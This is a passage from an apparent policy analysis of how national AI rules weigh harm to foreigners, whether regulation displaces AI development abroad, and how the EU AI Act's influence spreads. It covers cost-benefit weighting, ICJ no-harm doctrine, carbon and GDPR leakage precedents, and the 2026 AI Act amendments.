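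Neither side has strong evidence on whether American cuts lead other countries to reciprocate. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that using the full global value assumes that American cuts will prompt foreign ones worth 4.4 to 14.3 times the direct benefit to Americans, and warn that other countries might instead do less. Howard and Schwartz answer that countries negotiate repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish its absence. They estimate that foreign pledges for 2015 to 2030 would be worth $54 billion to $544 billion to the United States, but this estimate does not isolate the part that American policy caused. In *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, Kotchen finds in a theoretical model that every country would prefer a value above its purely domestic one, but that agreement on a single number is harder to reach than many people assume. Michael Greenstone, chief economist of Obama's Council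 of Economic Advisers, thought that the United States would probably drop its rules if it became clear that China would never cut its emissions.

US federal guidance has changed with the presidency. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for cost-benefit analysis, agencies were to focus on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced it that November. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version explained when agencies could consider global effects, such as when doing so might lead other countries to do the same. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The White House (2025) then ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, and *Comparing the Draft and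 Final Circular A-4* records that OMB did so in February 2025.

The administration went further in May 2025, when *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require and to count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. It also told them not to put a dollar value on the damage, on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great. A federal appeals court had rejected similar reasoning in 2008, ruling that an agency that had assigned dollar values to other uncertain effects of a fuel standard could not leave the benefit of lower carbon emissions at zero.

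The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a compromise in which the EPA would always report benefits to Americans alongside global benefits. Howard and Schwartz worry that an unreliable domestic number would mislead the public and suggest to other governments that the United States does not care about them. For AI, the compromise looks better than either number alone, because readers could see whether a decision depends on whom the regulator counts. The decision depends on this in the $400 billion example, but not at a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000.

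### Putting a value on foreign lives

A regulator can give harm to foreigners partial weight. Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, examine how US officials already value foreign lives and propose a default of spending domestic resources according to what the country's own residents would be willing to pay to protect people abroad. Dana (2009), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Civilizations in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tried to measure that willingness with internet surveys. The results suggest that Americans value foreign lives substantially, which makes it hard to defend the zero that many analyses assume. But survey respondents don't have to spend their own money. Gayer and Viscusi note that people spend far more on themselves than they give to charity, and infer that foreigners should get only a fractional weight.

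Giving even a small weight to foreign lives can change the result. In the $400 billion example, the benefit to foreigners at full weight is $7.68 trillion. The rule's domestic benefits fall $80 billion short of its cost, so it passes if a foreign life counts for at least about 1% of a domestic one, or roughly $104,000. Few people who accept any duty to foreigners would choose a lower weight for preventing their deaths. For an extreme global catastrophe, much of the philosophical dispute about the exact weight therefore doesn't affect the result.

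Rowell and Wexler's method has a serious flaw when the country itself creates the danger. It values foreigners' lives by how much residents care about them, so a country whose people disliked their neighbors could treat the neighbors' lives as nearly worthless. That is a poor basis for deciding how much risk to impose on others, though it may be tolerable for aid, which donors can direct as they like. Using the same $10 million for everyone is also a moral choice, because a strict willingness-to-pay calculation would give a lower value to the lives of poorer people, who can pay less for their own safety.

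### What the mandate allows

Officials' powers come from statutes, so they can't just adopt the moral argument they find best. US courts have mostly left agencies room to choose whether to count effects abroad. A Canadian mining company objected that the EPA had ignored foreign losses when it banned asbestos products, but in 1991 an appeals court ruled that the law did not require the agency to consider people outside the United States. In 2015 industry groups objected that the Department of Energy had counted global climate benefits when it set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators under a law about national energy needs. The following year a different appeals court found that the department had "acted reasonably" in counting them. This discretion is why White House guidance has mattered so much.

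AI laws differ in how far they let officials count harm to foreigners. Officials who apply California's SB 53 can count deaths in any country. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of significant impact on the EU market, so an official in Brussels would have a weak legal basis for requiring a safeguard solely to protect people in Nigeria. This will seldom matter in practice, since a safeguard built into a model during training protects people in both places. It is more likely to matter for exports, or for versions of a model that a company offers only outside Europe.

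### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

International law comes closer to the argument from harm. Under a long-standing customary rule, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, a state must use the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to climate change in an advisory opinion. The Court held that the rule covers a global process with countless contributors, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm, such as a factory polluting a shared river. It also described the duty as one of due diligence, which requires a state to take appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures, assess risks, notify and consult other states, and enforce its own rules. A state does not breach this duty merely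 because harm occurs.

The ICJ's climate opinion is not binding but offers authoritative guidance, as Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) explains. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, not only to the neighbors they injure. According to Bloomsbury Professional's *The ICJ's Landmark Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Court created no direct duties for companies but confirmed that states must regulate them, so a government cannot excuse itself because private companies produce the emissions. This point is relevant to AI because most frontier developers are also private companies.

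The opinion is about greenhouse gases, and extending it to AI would take several further steps. Three points favor the extension. First, the environmental duty grew out of a broader no-harm principle in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which was not about the environment. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn them. Second, the Court took its account of due diligence partly from a case on the duty to prevent genocide, where the danger came from other people's deliberate acts, as it does when someone misuses an AI model. Third, the measures that due diligence requires, such as risk assessment and notice to other states, would suit frontier AI well.

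However, the Court framed the duty as one to protect the environment. A cyberattack on foreign hospitals would fall outside that wording, and a pathogen that infects only people probably would too. The Court called for a stringent standard because the science of climate change is "indisputably established," with decades of assessments and several treaties behind it. No comparable assessments or treaties exist for loss of control over AI. Read cautiously, the opinion implies that a state may breach the general no-harm principle if it knows of a serious, specific danger from a model on its territory and does nothing. That is much weaker than a duty to maximize global safety, and the Court did not say what weight regulators should give a foreign life in a cost-benefit analysis.

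Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, sees a larger shift in the opinion because the Court used the phrase "trustees of humanity". He argues that the opinion supports his theory by rejecting a purely domestic idea of what sovereigns are responsible for. However, the Court used the phrase when discussing what the present generation owes to future ones, which is different from telling a regulator to count harm to foreigners who are alive today.

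### The regulator and the outside judge

A regulator decides how to use the powers its legislature has granted, while a researcher comparing countries, or a foreign government deciding how to respond to one, judges how a country's whole regime affects the world. These outsiders aren't bound by the regulator's statute and have no compatriots in that country to favor. Miller's argument is about what members of a nation owe one another, so it gives these outsiders no reason to discount harm to anyone.

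The official and the outside judge can therefore disagree about the $400 billion rule without either being mistaken. An official whose mandate covers only residents does the job properly by rejecting it. The outside judge can still find that the regime gave up $7.6 trillion of net benefit to the world, and should criticize the legislators who wrote the mandate, since they could change it.

Counting everyone means counting their losses from the rules as well as their gains. Gayer and Viscusi insist on this for carbon, and Howard and Schwartz accept part of it, agreeing that an analysis should include any increase in emissions when factories move abroad. An AI rule that delays a useful medical model by a year harms patients in every country that would have used it. The accounting identity omits this loss because G measures only the change in expected harm from AI. Anyone judging whether a regime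 is good for the world, and not only whether it makes the world safer, has to count the lost benefits separately, including those of foreigners.

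## Displacement of AI development to other countries

When a company warns that a new AI law will drive it out of a country, it may have any of four things in mind:

- It may relocate, moving its headquarters and research staff abroad.
- It may stay but put new investment elsewhere, for example by opening its next laboratory in Singapore instead of Paris. Founders who set up a new company abroad from the start have the same effect.
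- It may keep its staff at home and move computing, by training or running its models in a foreign data center.
- It may withhold a product from the country's customers and go on building it in the same place.

When a company withholds a product from a country, the product's development does not move. If Meta keeps a model out of Europe, its engineers in California still build it, and people outside Europe face the same risk from it as before. Public debate often confuses withholding a product with moving its development. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI built its models in the United States, so if it had carried out the threat, Europeans would have lost access to a chatbot, but development would have stayed where it was.

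### The break-even displacement rate

Suppose a country hosts an amount Q of AI development, and each unit causes expected worldwide harm r. A new rule lowers this to r' for the development that stays. A share d, the displacement rate, moves because of the rule to a country where each unit causes harm ρ. Worldwide harm was Qr before the rule. It is now Q[(1 − d)r' + dρ], so the change is

−Q(r − r') + dQ(ρ − r')

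The first part is H in the accounting identity and the second is D. If ρ is greater than r', world risk falls only if

d < (r − r') / (ρ − r')

If r = 1, r' = 0.6 and ρ = 1.4, the rule removes 0.4 units of harm from each unit of development that stays, and each unit that leaves causes 0.8 more than it would have under the rule. The break-even rate is therefore 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If Q is 100 and 30% leaves, H is −40 and D is +24, so the world is safer by 16. The government counts only harm produced at home, so it can report a 58% cut, from 100 to 42. If 70% leaves, harm at home falls further, to 18, but the world is worse off by 16.

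A rule can backfire only if the new host is more dangerous than the old one was before the rule. The tanneries polluted exactly as much after moving as before, so their break-even rate was 100%.

An effective rule can still do net good at a higher rate of displacement than a weak one. In the example, the break-even rate would be 20% if the rule lowered r' only to 0.9, and 67% if it lowered r' to 0.2. The worst rule is therefore one that costs companies a lot and makes them only slightly safer. Stricter rules may also drive more companies away, so a government cannot assume that tightening a rule will help.

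Some development may stop instead of moving. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organizations abandon AI systems, lists both legal worries and "regulatory flight" from strict regions among the reasons. If a tenth of the development in the example ended, the break-even rate would rise from 50% to 57.5%, but the world would also lose any good that development would have done.

Two features of frontier AI make the formula harder to apply. First, many countries with a frontier developer have only one, so d is likely to be close to either zero or 100%, and the regulator has to compare the break-even rate with the probability that the company leaves. Second, some companies are more careless than others, and if those leave first, a small share of the activity can account for a large share of the risk that moves abroad. Nobody has measured r, r' or ρ for AI, so the formula is mainly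 useful for testing arguments. Someone who predicts that a law will backfire has to show that many developers will leave and that they will be more dangerous where they go.

### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the decision to leave as part of a three-step game. First, a government regulates what companies do on its territory. Each company then either complies or evades the rules by moving an activity to a country with looser ones, while still hoping to sell to the first country's customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds compliance too costly and expects evasion to fail gives up the market.

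A company that delivers its product over the internet can evade a country's rules much more easily than a carmaker, whose cars customs officers can seize at the border. Google scanned books for its Google Books service in the United States, where the courts accepted its fair-use defense, and then offered the service to Europeans without copying anything in the EU. AI companies may similarly be able to train models outside the EU and sell them in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

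Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to pursue them. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. The EU's AI Act covered foreign systems from the start, partly "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", according to its Recital 22, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes.

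A law's territorial reach therefore affects which of the four responses it provokes. Under the AI Act, a developer that wants European customers gains little by moving from Paris to Zurich, but it may have a reason to withhold its product from the EU. A law that covered only training within the country would encourage the developer to move its training runs abroad.

Governments also compete for companies. Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation, and the well-paid jobs and exports they brought gave it more reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Such competition would raise both d and ρ, because more companies would move and their new host would have a financial interest in lax oversight. In a shorter article, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's executive order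 of January 2025, which withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. But governments that see AI as vital to national security may also try to keep the companies they already have, and the US government has unusually strong means of doing so.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that these companies probably couldn't leave against the president's will. To escape American control completely, a company would need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because the government could still reach a company that kept using American cloud providers.

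The president controls exports of advanced chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover a company shipping its own chips abroad. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress. A frontier developer could hardly leave in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers usually move them in batches of a few thousand.

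The company could abandon its American assets and start again. It would then lose its American investors, its American cloud providers, and every international bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States. Replacing the chips would be hard because the US government could threaten manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. Redwood Research concludes that the company would fall behind its competitors unless it had been extremely far ahead.

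Commenters on the post disputed several steps. One asked how this fits with the US government letting Nvidia sell chips to China and companies build data centers in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence that the government might be more permissive, but replied that American companies profit from chip exports, while the country would gain little if a developer left. Others pointed out that, over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters more than where today's chips are, and that most chip manufacturing is already outside the United States. This is a good objection to relying on the location of existing hardware, although the US government's power over manufacturers partly answers it.

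Another commenter doubted that export rules cover model weights, the trained parameters that a departing company would most want to take. A later order weakened this objection by showing how fast the government can act without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the process but took the models offline the same day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by July 1. However, the order restricted foreigners' use of the models, which is different from stopping a company from moving its weights.

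The emergency powers are less certain to cover model weights. The act that grants them exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok. Whether model weights qualify as such materials is an open legal question. The export rules do not depend on the answer, so the post's overall argument still holds, but it has less legal support than the post assumes.

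Staff can move abroad even if their companies can't. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and the US government did not try to stop them. The post's author agrees that staff can leave but argues that they cannot take the money, chips or intellectual property they would need to catch up. Lack of money may be the largest obstacle. One commenter cited venture investment of $340 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

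The argument is weaker against a gradual move. If a company builds half of its new data centers abroad, there is no obvious moment for the president to intervene. Redwood Research expects the government to resist this too, and points to a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. But the next administration dropped that rule, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi with the administration's support. Cheap energy and foreign capital can be reason enough for such projects, so they count as displacement only if the companies would have built at home without regulation. Chinese developers also use data centers abroad, mainly to get chips they cannot import.

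Smaller countries have almost none of these powers. France could not cut Mistral off from chips or dollar banking. Google could decide internally to move a project from DeepMind, its London laboratory, to California, and would not have to announce it. A British or French rule could therefore cause much more displacement than an American one. The effect on world risk might still be modest, because developers would most likely move to the United States, where the state laws of California, New York and Illinois would apply to them. Developers that left the United States would be harder to bring back under any kind of supervision, but they are also the least able to leave.

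### Displacement in other industries

Economists have measured displacement in industries that have been regulated for longer than AI. In most of their estimates, regulation pushes some activity elsewhere, but less than it removes where it applies.

For carbon, the usual measure is the leakage rate, the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of them simulations. Typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean was 6% when the regulating countries also charged for the carbon in imports.

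Leakage rates and displacement rates measure different things. World emissions rise only when leakage exceeds 100%, whereas the rule in the worked example backfires when 50% of development leaves. In that example, 14% leakage would mean a displacement rate of only about 4%, because most of the fall at home comes from cleaner production by those who stay.

Studies of actual trade give mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in trade flows after the EU made factories hold permits for their emissions, but permits were cheap in those years and many factories received them free. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

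Companies may move more of their work in response to regulation if they already have facilities elsewhere. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) compared industrial plants before and after California introduced a carbon market. Companies that were short of money shifted production and emissions to underused plants they already owned in other states, while companies with easier access to finance did not. An AI company with data centers in several countries can also move work between them, but the largest developers have found it easy to raise money, which makes them more like the companies that did not shift production.

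Regulation can shift business to foreign-regulated firms within the same country, as happened in British banking. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studies the period from 1998 to 2007, when the British regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. Banks whose requirements rose reduced their lending relative to banks whose requirements did not. British branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, then lent more and replaced about a third of the lost credit. Similarly, customers of a regulated AI developer may switch to a foreign one unless the law also covers imported models.

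Privacy law is the closest precedent in subject matter. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% in number and 39.6% in average size. These figures do not measure how much investment moved. If EU deals fall from 100 to 90 because ten investors go to America, and American deals rise from 100 to 110, the comparison shows a gap of 20 although only ten deals have moved. If the ten investors keep their money in the bank instead, American deals stay at 100 and the comparison shows a gap of ten although no deals have moved.

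Other studies of the same law suggest that much of the activity shrank rather than moved. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) found that EU companies cut their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that half as many new ones arrived. Apps that are never built are a loss to the people who would have used them, but they do not add to risk in other countries.

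Whether a developer leaves a country depends as much on how easily it can move as on the cost of the rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of new digital tokens after July 2017, when US securities regulators warned that such sales could fall under their laws. Issuers could sell worldwide over the internet, so moving to Europe may have cost them very little. The same reasoning suggests that a small AI start-up that rents computing by the hour will move much more readily than a developer with several billion dollars in buildings and power contracts.

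Carbon and banking are imperfect comparisons for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but the harm from an AI model depends on who built it and how carefully, so a low displacement rate is less reassuring for AI. Averages over thousands of factories are also of little use for predicting what a handful of frontier developers will do. Part of carbon leakage happens because oil becomes cheaper when some countries burn less of it, which leads others to burn more. Something similar could happen with chips while they are scarce. If a rule led developers in one country to order fewer, foreign developers could buy the chips they gave up, and development would shift abroad without any company moving.

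### AI companies that moved and products that stayed away

No frontier developer is known to have changed countries to escape AI safety rules. The companies that have moved are smaller, and they moved for other reasons.

Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began in China. In the summer of 2025 it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and became a Singapore company. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let its parent company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. China then blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and by August 2026 Meta was set to unwind it completely, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

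Manus's departure from China shows that a small AI company can relocate within months, and that its former government can sometimes still exercise power over it afterwards. But Manus left China because of American investment rules, so the case is weak evidence on whether safety duties drive companies out of the country that imposes them.

In September 2026, Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) reported that Langdock, a fast-growing German start-up, had gone the other way, moving its legal headquarters from the US to Germany, which has the stricter AI law. It called this "a highly unusual move". A change of legal headquarters is poor evidence of displacement in either direction, because the engineers and computers may stay where they were. Anyone estimating d would have to track the engineers and computers.

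Governments have also started to recruit AI companies. After the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore bringing the company to Europe. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company". A sudden restriction by the home government, rather than a stricter safety standard, gave Austria its opening. Pröll acknowledged that people would doubt it could be done, and the American powers described above give them good reason to.

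Examples of withheld products are easier to find. In 2024 Apple and Meta both kept new AI products out of the EU. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and its terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred European companies from using its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after launching them in the US.

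Apple cited the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, and Meta's dispute was largely about using Europeans' personal data for training, so neither company was mainly objecting to AI safety rules. Both kept developing their models in the United States, and the displacement rate was therefore zero. European users got the products late or not at all, which gave them some protection if the products were dangerous.

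## The spread of one country's AI rules to others

A company that stays in the European market has to follow EU rules there, and following them everywhere may be cheaper. This is the de facto form of the Brussels effect, a term coined by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In the de jure form, other legislatures adopt EU-style laws. Both forms count toward S, the term for the spread of rules in the accounting identity.

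### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory explains why companies often keep to EU standards even in countries with looser ones. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions on which it depends:

- The market must be so large that companies don't want to lose it. The EU has about 450 million consumers.
- The regulator must have the capacity to write good rules and enforce them.
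- The standards must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
- The target must be inelastic, meaning that the regulated business can't easily escape by moving. Investors can send their money to another country, but a company that wants German customers can't move the customers.
- The product must be non-divisible, meaning that one version for the whole world is cheaper or easier to make than a separate version for Europe.

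Non-divisibility is usually a matter of cost. Suppose a company already makes a version of its product that complies with EU rules, and earns $2 billion a year outside Europe. A second version for the rest of the world would cost $50 million a year to maintain. If the EU version would earn 1% less abroad, selling it everywhere would cost the company only $20 million a year, so it will sell one version. If the EU version would earn 5% less, the loss would be $100 million, so the company will make two. A rule has to be stricter than foreign rules to change anything abroad, but the more it costs companies to follow, the more they gain by following it only in Europe.

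Siegmann and Anderljung add that the cost of a second version depends on how early in development it must diverge from the first. If a rule affects a basic design choice, the company has to maintain two sets of technology from that point on. They call this "early forking".

People often use "Brussels effect" for any European influence. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four channels: EU law applies directly to foreign companies whose actions affect the EU; foreign legislatures emulate it; companies voluntarily apply it to their business elsewhere; and international agreements and technical standards incorporate it. The distinction affects what counts as evidence. When an American company changes its product for European customers, it is obeying EU law, and the gain to those customers belongs in H. Only what the company changes for customers elsewhere belongs in S. Greenleaf also notes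 that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, owes much of its influence to foreign legislatures that adopted large parts of it, a different process from the market pressure Bradford first described.

### Duties on the model and duties on the service

A frontier developer usually trains one large model and sells access to it in many countries. Training a second model at the scale of California's threshold would cost about $140 million in computing alone, by the estimate given earlier. So if the EU requires the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, customers in Brazil will almost certainly get the safer model too. But if the EU requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the developer can show it only to users in Europe.

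Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, apply Bradford's conditions to the AI Act and find that general-purpose models fit them best. Many smaller companies build their products on these models, so a change in the model carries over to those products even if their makers have never read the Act. The developer also can't easily avoid the rules, because the computing threshold or a decision by the Commission determines whether its model poses systemic risk. The maker of a hiring tool can avoid them more easily, by declaring, without an outside check, that its tool does not pose a high risk. Bans hardly spread through the market, because companies can keep selling the banned systems elsewhere.

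But many safeguards for frontier models are separate from the model itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, shows how a duty's effect abroad can depend on which safeguard a developer chooses. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, including general image generators without reasonable safeguards against such use. Its preamble suggests several safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Cleaning the data protects people everywhere, but a developer can turn on an output filter only for European users. Refusal training falls in between. It happens late in development and costs far less than training a new model, so a company could afford to make two versions.

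Testing duties are also only partly non-divisible. If a test finds that a model can help design a pathogen, the finding applies to the same model in every country. But people outside Europe benefit only if the developer then fixes the model or holds it back everywhere. The developer could instead block the dangerous requests only in Europe, withhold the model only from Europe, or release it elsewhere first and test it before the European launch.

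A government that wants its rules to protect people abroad should apply as many of them as it can to training, and require developers to fix the problems their tests reveal by changing the model itself. For catastrophic risk, this matters more than how many countries copy the law.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT appeared, when the AI Act was still a proposal that dealt mainly with high-risk uses. They estimated that these uses made up 5–15% of the EU market for AI. They expected companies to voluntarily apply the rules outside the EU for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, but thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. They also thought developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, might comply so that their customers'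 products would meet EU requirements by default.

They expected other countries, especially the EU's close trading partners, to copy the EU's AI Act in their own laws. They thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt parts of it, because China had borrowed from EU law before. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect US rules to be stricter than the EU's.

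In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler made a more limited forecast the same year. He agreed that the Act would affect AI inside physical products, because a factory saves money by running one production line. But foreign manufacturers and governments would help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. For software, he distinguished global platforms from local systems. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users in many countries, so the company would find it hard to change them for Europe alone. A firm that builds a separate model for each employer to screen job applications could follow the Act for its European clients only. Engler wrote that software is more flexible than a production line and that human oversight is too expensive to provide where it isn't required.

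Engler expected most websites to notify users everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that such labels would spread. In both forecasts, the main test was the high-risk rules, which have not yet taken effect.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. EU governments approved them on June 29, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The changes took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

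Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments also confirm that if a company has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design significantly. A company with a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years.

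Other changes were smaller. AI in machinery moved to a separate law, and companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. The ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on December 2, 2026. Developers whose systems were already on the market in August had until that day to mark AI-generated content in a way machines can detect.

The official reason for the delays was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but there was also political pressure. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that objections from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians had already led the Commission to consider a pause in 2025.

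The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. They also gave the AI Office the power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, to inspect premises, and to impose daily penalties to force a company to cooperate. People who care about discrimination in hiring have good reason to see the amendments as a retreat, but the amendments have so far done little to weaken protections against pathogens or loss of control.

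### What companies have done

The most cited evidence for a de facto effect is an analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide, published in July 2026 by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. It reported that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, only 13% of the companies in the sample have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those refer to the Act. That makes about 205 companies, of which about 96, or 3% of the sample, are outside the EU. Roughly a third of the 96 are American.

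The 47% share also can't show whether foreign companies cite the Act often, because that depends on how many of the sampled companies are foreign. If 80% of them were, about 4% of foreign companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18% of EU companies.

A company can also cite the Act in its annual report without changing any product to comply with it. The Foundation's database draws on public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Companies' practices look much weaker in the same database. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies conduct no assessments of their AI's impact, and Hajdari reports that only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

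Even full compliance by a foreign company would not prove a Brussels effect, because the company may be complying only for its European customers. Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company's headquarters alone do not determine whether it has one. The Act binds American companies that sell AI systems in Europe, and many of the American companies that cite it do a lot of business there. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that is hopeful about the Act's reach, acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

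Frontier developers provide somewhat better evidence. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. These companies sell largely the same models everywhere, so any changes the code leads them to make in training will reach customers outside Europe. But many of them had already promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the Act took effect, so the Act has contributed less than a list of signatories suggests.

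A convincing study would compare the safeguards on the same model in Paris and São Paulo, before and after a duty under the EU AI Act began to apply. If a new safeguard appeared in both cities, and competitors without European customers did not add it, the Act would be the likely cause. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to observe an effect.

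### Laws modelled on the AI Act

Foreign legislatures have been slower to copy the AI Act than the GDPR. An early survey by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had passed two laws that resembled the EU's. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law anyway, so this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

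The most important case is South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, describes it as the second comprehensive regime after the EU's. Like the EU's, it covers foreign companies (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, says the law follows the example of the EU and Colorado, and describes three parts: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance duties.

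The Korean law is much lighter, however. It has no list of banned practices, and developers of high-impact systems don't need an outside audit before launch. CEPA puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for the worst violations. The Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

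*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports officials' claim that Korea was the first country to set legal safety duties for frontier AI models. The claim holds only because the EU and California, which both acted earlier, are not countries. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the American figure rather than the European one, so Korea did not simply copy the EU. The figure appeared in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI before US states adopted it, and it has remained in use since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the US federal government would not lead with a strict law, but American ideas have spread anyway.

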